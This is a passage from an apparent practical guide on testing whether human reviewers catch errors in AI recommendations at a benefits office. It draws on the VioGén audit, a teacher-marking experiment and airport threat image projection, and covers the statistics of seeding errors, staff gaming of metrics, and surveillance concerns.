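| Team | Wrong refusals it overrides | Correct refusals it overrides | Wrong refusals it lets stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Is right about half its overrides | 10 | 10 | 10 |
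| Overrides 20 files at random | 1 | 19 | 19 |

We can't tell which team VioGén's officers resembled without knowing how often the calculated level was wrong and whether officers raised it in the right cases. The auditors had no access to the ministry's data. They took the 95% from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona, five years before the ministry introduced the version they were auditing. Officers could also raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who considered it too high had to keep it, and this appeared in the statistics as agreement.

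The audit also contains better evidence about support. About 27,000 officers monitored VioGén cases, but only 2,000 of them specialised in gender violence. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza (2020), who observed that officers relied more on the calculated level when the pandemic increased their workload. This change is more informative than the rate itself, because the cases are unlikely to have become easier just as officers became busier. The benefits office can look for a similar change. If reviewers override 5% of refusals on quiet days and 3% on busy days, and the claims are otherwise similar, they are probably missing about eight more errors in every 400 refusals on busy days.

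The ministry rejected the audit. Ministry sources told elDiario.es that the report lacked academic rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007. The auditors had warned that their interviews with women who had been through the system were not representative. But the 95% figure did not come from those interviews, and the ministry had refused to provide the data that would have allowed a larger study.

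In 2025 the ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2, which doesn't have a "no risk" level and requires police to collect more information about each woman's circumstances. Sanz Gallardo still cites the 95% figure as the audit's finding, but it dates from 2014 and can't show how officers use the new version.

### Why an override is not proof of good review

Agreeing with an AI may prove little about whether a reviewer was paying attention, and overriding it may not prove much either. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well experts correct mistakes when the right answer is known. Megalokonomou says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that the standard reassurance about AI is "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work", and that the researchers wanted to test it.

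Researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, which made the proposed mark too harsh, and for others it was 2, which made the proposed mark too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

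| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the correction under the "colleague" label, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The label made no statistically significant difference for the lenient mark.

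The proposed mark was three points out, and on average teachers left about half of that error or more in place, even though the answer was on the page. These averages combine teachers who corrected the mark fully with others who changed little or nothing. A teacher who raised the harsh 5 to a 6 overrode the AI but still left the pupil two points short, and an office that counted overrides would record this as a success. The benefits office should therefore check whether the final decision was right, including the amount it pays, and not only whether the reviewer changed the recommendation.

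The experiment also suggests testing reviewers on errors in both directions, since people who correct an AI's overly generous decisions may not correct its overly harsh ones. In the benefits office, the harsh errors are the wrong refusals. The evidence is limited because each teacher marked one exercise in a survey and no pupil's mark depended on it. Reviewers at work seldom have a list of correct answers, so they may do worse, although they also have more reason to care.

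### Seeded errors and the airport model

An office can test its own reviewers in a similar way by adding deliberate errors to their queue. Many airports test their security officers like this, using threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was projected. If it was, the officer has to inspect the bag again without the projected image.

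The fake threats also help officers stay alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people missed a larger share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They looked at fewer objects in each image and decided faster that nothing was there. Real bombs are so rare that, without the fake threats, officers would get almost no practice or feedback. EU rules also support officers by limiting X-ray inspection to 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

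There is good evidence that officers' scores on projected threats reflect how well they find prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a prohibited item through security in baggage. When an officer's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were almost 50% higher. But officers found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. The scores are therefore better for comparing officers, or tracking the same airport over time, than for predicting how many real threats officers will find.

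### How many seeds an office needs

Suppose the benefits office seeds 30 wrong refusals and its reviewers catch 18, or 60%. The true rate could be quite different, because 30 is a small sample. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96.

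| Seeds caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 58% | 32% to 81% |
| 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

With 30 seeds, the office can't tell whether its reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors or three-quarters of them. With 200, it can be fairly confident that they catch more than half and miss at least a third. It would also have a good chance of noticing if the catch rate later fell to 40%.

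Eight seeds a day would add up to 200 in 25 working days. At 12 minutes each, they would take 96 minutes a day, or a third of one reviewer's time. The office has just enough capacity for them, since 17 reviewers can handle 408 files a day at that pace.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers correctly override 12 real errors a day and catch 60% of seeds, there are probably about 20 real errors a day (12 ÷ 0.6), of which they miss eight. The interval from 200 seeds gives a range of about six to 11 missed errors a day, while 30 seeds would give a range of about four to 16. This calculation works only if the seeds are about as hard to spot as the real errors.

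Scoring individual reviewers takes far more seeds. Over those 25 days, each reviewer would see about 12, and the interval for 7 out of 12 is too wide to justify praising or retraining anyone. At the airport, each officer had to see roughly 100 projected threats before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% when a score has consequences for the officer, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 threats. At eight seeds a day, the benefits office would need over 200 working days to show each reviewer 100. The airport's numbers won't transfer exactly, but they are a strong reason to report results for the whole team.

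Some of the test files should contain a correct recommendation. Otherwise, a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

### Safety, fairness and realism

Seeds must not cause harm. In the benefits office, each seed should have an invented claimant, and the software should block any letter or payment whatever the reviewer decides. If the office alters a real claim instead, a reviewer must decide the original afterwards, just as airport officers look at the bag again. Hospitals should use old scans from closed cases and keep them out of urgent queues, where a fake emergency could delay a real patient. Software that runs AI agents should not carry out a seeded command, even if the supervisor approves it.

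Staff should know that seeds exist, roughly how many there are and what managers will do with the results, but not which files they are. The officers in the airport study knew about the monitoring. Soon after each seed, reviewers should learn the answer and how they could have spotted it, because this feedback is a large part of the benefit. When a reviewer misses a seed, managers should first check whether the support was adequate. If most of the team misses seeds with a fifth payday, the sheet or the screen is a more likely cause than 17 separate lapses of attention.

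Realistic seeds are hard to make. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 airport officers searched images that included projected threats. About one projected threat in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray. This made threats somewhat easier to find, but the researchers estimated that removing the fault would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Easy bags mattered more. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower without them, and a real attacker would probably not choose one.

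Reviewers would also recognise a test if it used an invented payslip with perfect formatting and a claimant called Test Person. The best seeds for the benefits office are copies of real errors found on appeal, with the names and figures changed but the original bad scans kept. They should include ordinary and difficult claims in roughly the proportions that reviewers see. Someone outside the team can try to pick the seeds out from among real files, and the office should replace any that are easy to spot.

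Seeds also become less useful over time. At the airport, average detection rose over the four years to about 90%, and the differences between officers became too small to measure well. The researchers could not tell whether officers had improved or had started to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. Even a new set tests only errors that somebody thought of, so the office still needs appeals and random rechecks to find the others. Buser and colleagues likewise advise airports to keep covert tests, partly because officers who see threats only through projection may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no fake is present.

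### Gaming and surveillance

Any of these measures can become unreliable if managers turn it into a target. Reviewers can leave files open to raise their average time, or reject borderline recommendations to record more overrides. Analysts can close flags with "no action needed". Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their projection scores, which gives officers a reason to learn what the fakes look like.

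Reading the measures together partly guards against gaming, because artificially raising one often changes another. Unnecessary overrides will show up in the blind recheck, and closing a flag without a repair will leave the error rate unchanged. Avoiding individual targets helps more. Managers then lose a simple way to rank their staff, but 12 seeds per reviewer are too few for a reliable ranking anyway.

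The objection that these tests amount to surveillance is harder to answer. An office that logs every document reviewers open, times every file and plants fake cases may be watching its reviewers more closely than it watches the AI. Reviewers who feel watched may also stop reporting their own mistakes, and the office would then lose some of its best information.

Some records are still necessary. They can protect a reviewer by proving that he or she had only six minutes for a difficult file, and employers in Colorado will need such evidence to show that a person really made the decision. The office can limit the intrusion by giving managers only team totals, letting reviewers see their own results and deleting individual logs after a fixed period. It should put these limits in writing. If a reviewer seems to be struggling, a trainer can learn more about the cause by sitting with them for a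 few files than by looking at a score. The auditor should also ask in the interviews whether anyone's log has ever come up in an appraisal, because a single case could make the whole team stop trusting the promise that logs won't be used that way.

### Warning signs and first remedies

The causes in this table are likely ones, and the auditor should check them before the office spends money on a remedy.

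| Warning sign | Support that is probably missing | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard files take no longer than simple ones | Time | Remove daily targets and time careful reviews of each kind of case |
| The override rate falls on busy days | Time | Limit the files per reviewer and hold the rest for the next day |
| Reviewers catch most seeds but miss one kind | Documentation | Add that kind of error to the sheet and practise on old cases |
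| Reviewers can't say which version they are using | Documentation | Name one person who updates the sheet before each new version |
| Two reviewers override different files | Documentation of the rule, or a way to settle it | Have the team leader decide the disputed cases and write down the answer |
| Nobody has escalated a case for a month | Escalation that staff trust | Ask reviewers privately why, and count an escalated case as finished work |
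| A test question gets only an acknowledgement | Someone with time and authority to answer | Appoint a deputy and free some of the recipient's time |
| Reviewers notice errors but confirm them anyway | Authority to override | Tell team leaders in writing that overrides need no permission |
| The same error recurs for weeks and nobody flags it | Pattern flags | Have an analyst group the overrides every week |
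| Most flags are closed but error rates stay the same | Someone with the power to repair or suspend the system | Reopen the flags and give each one to a manager who can do either |
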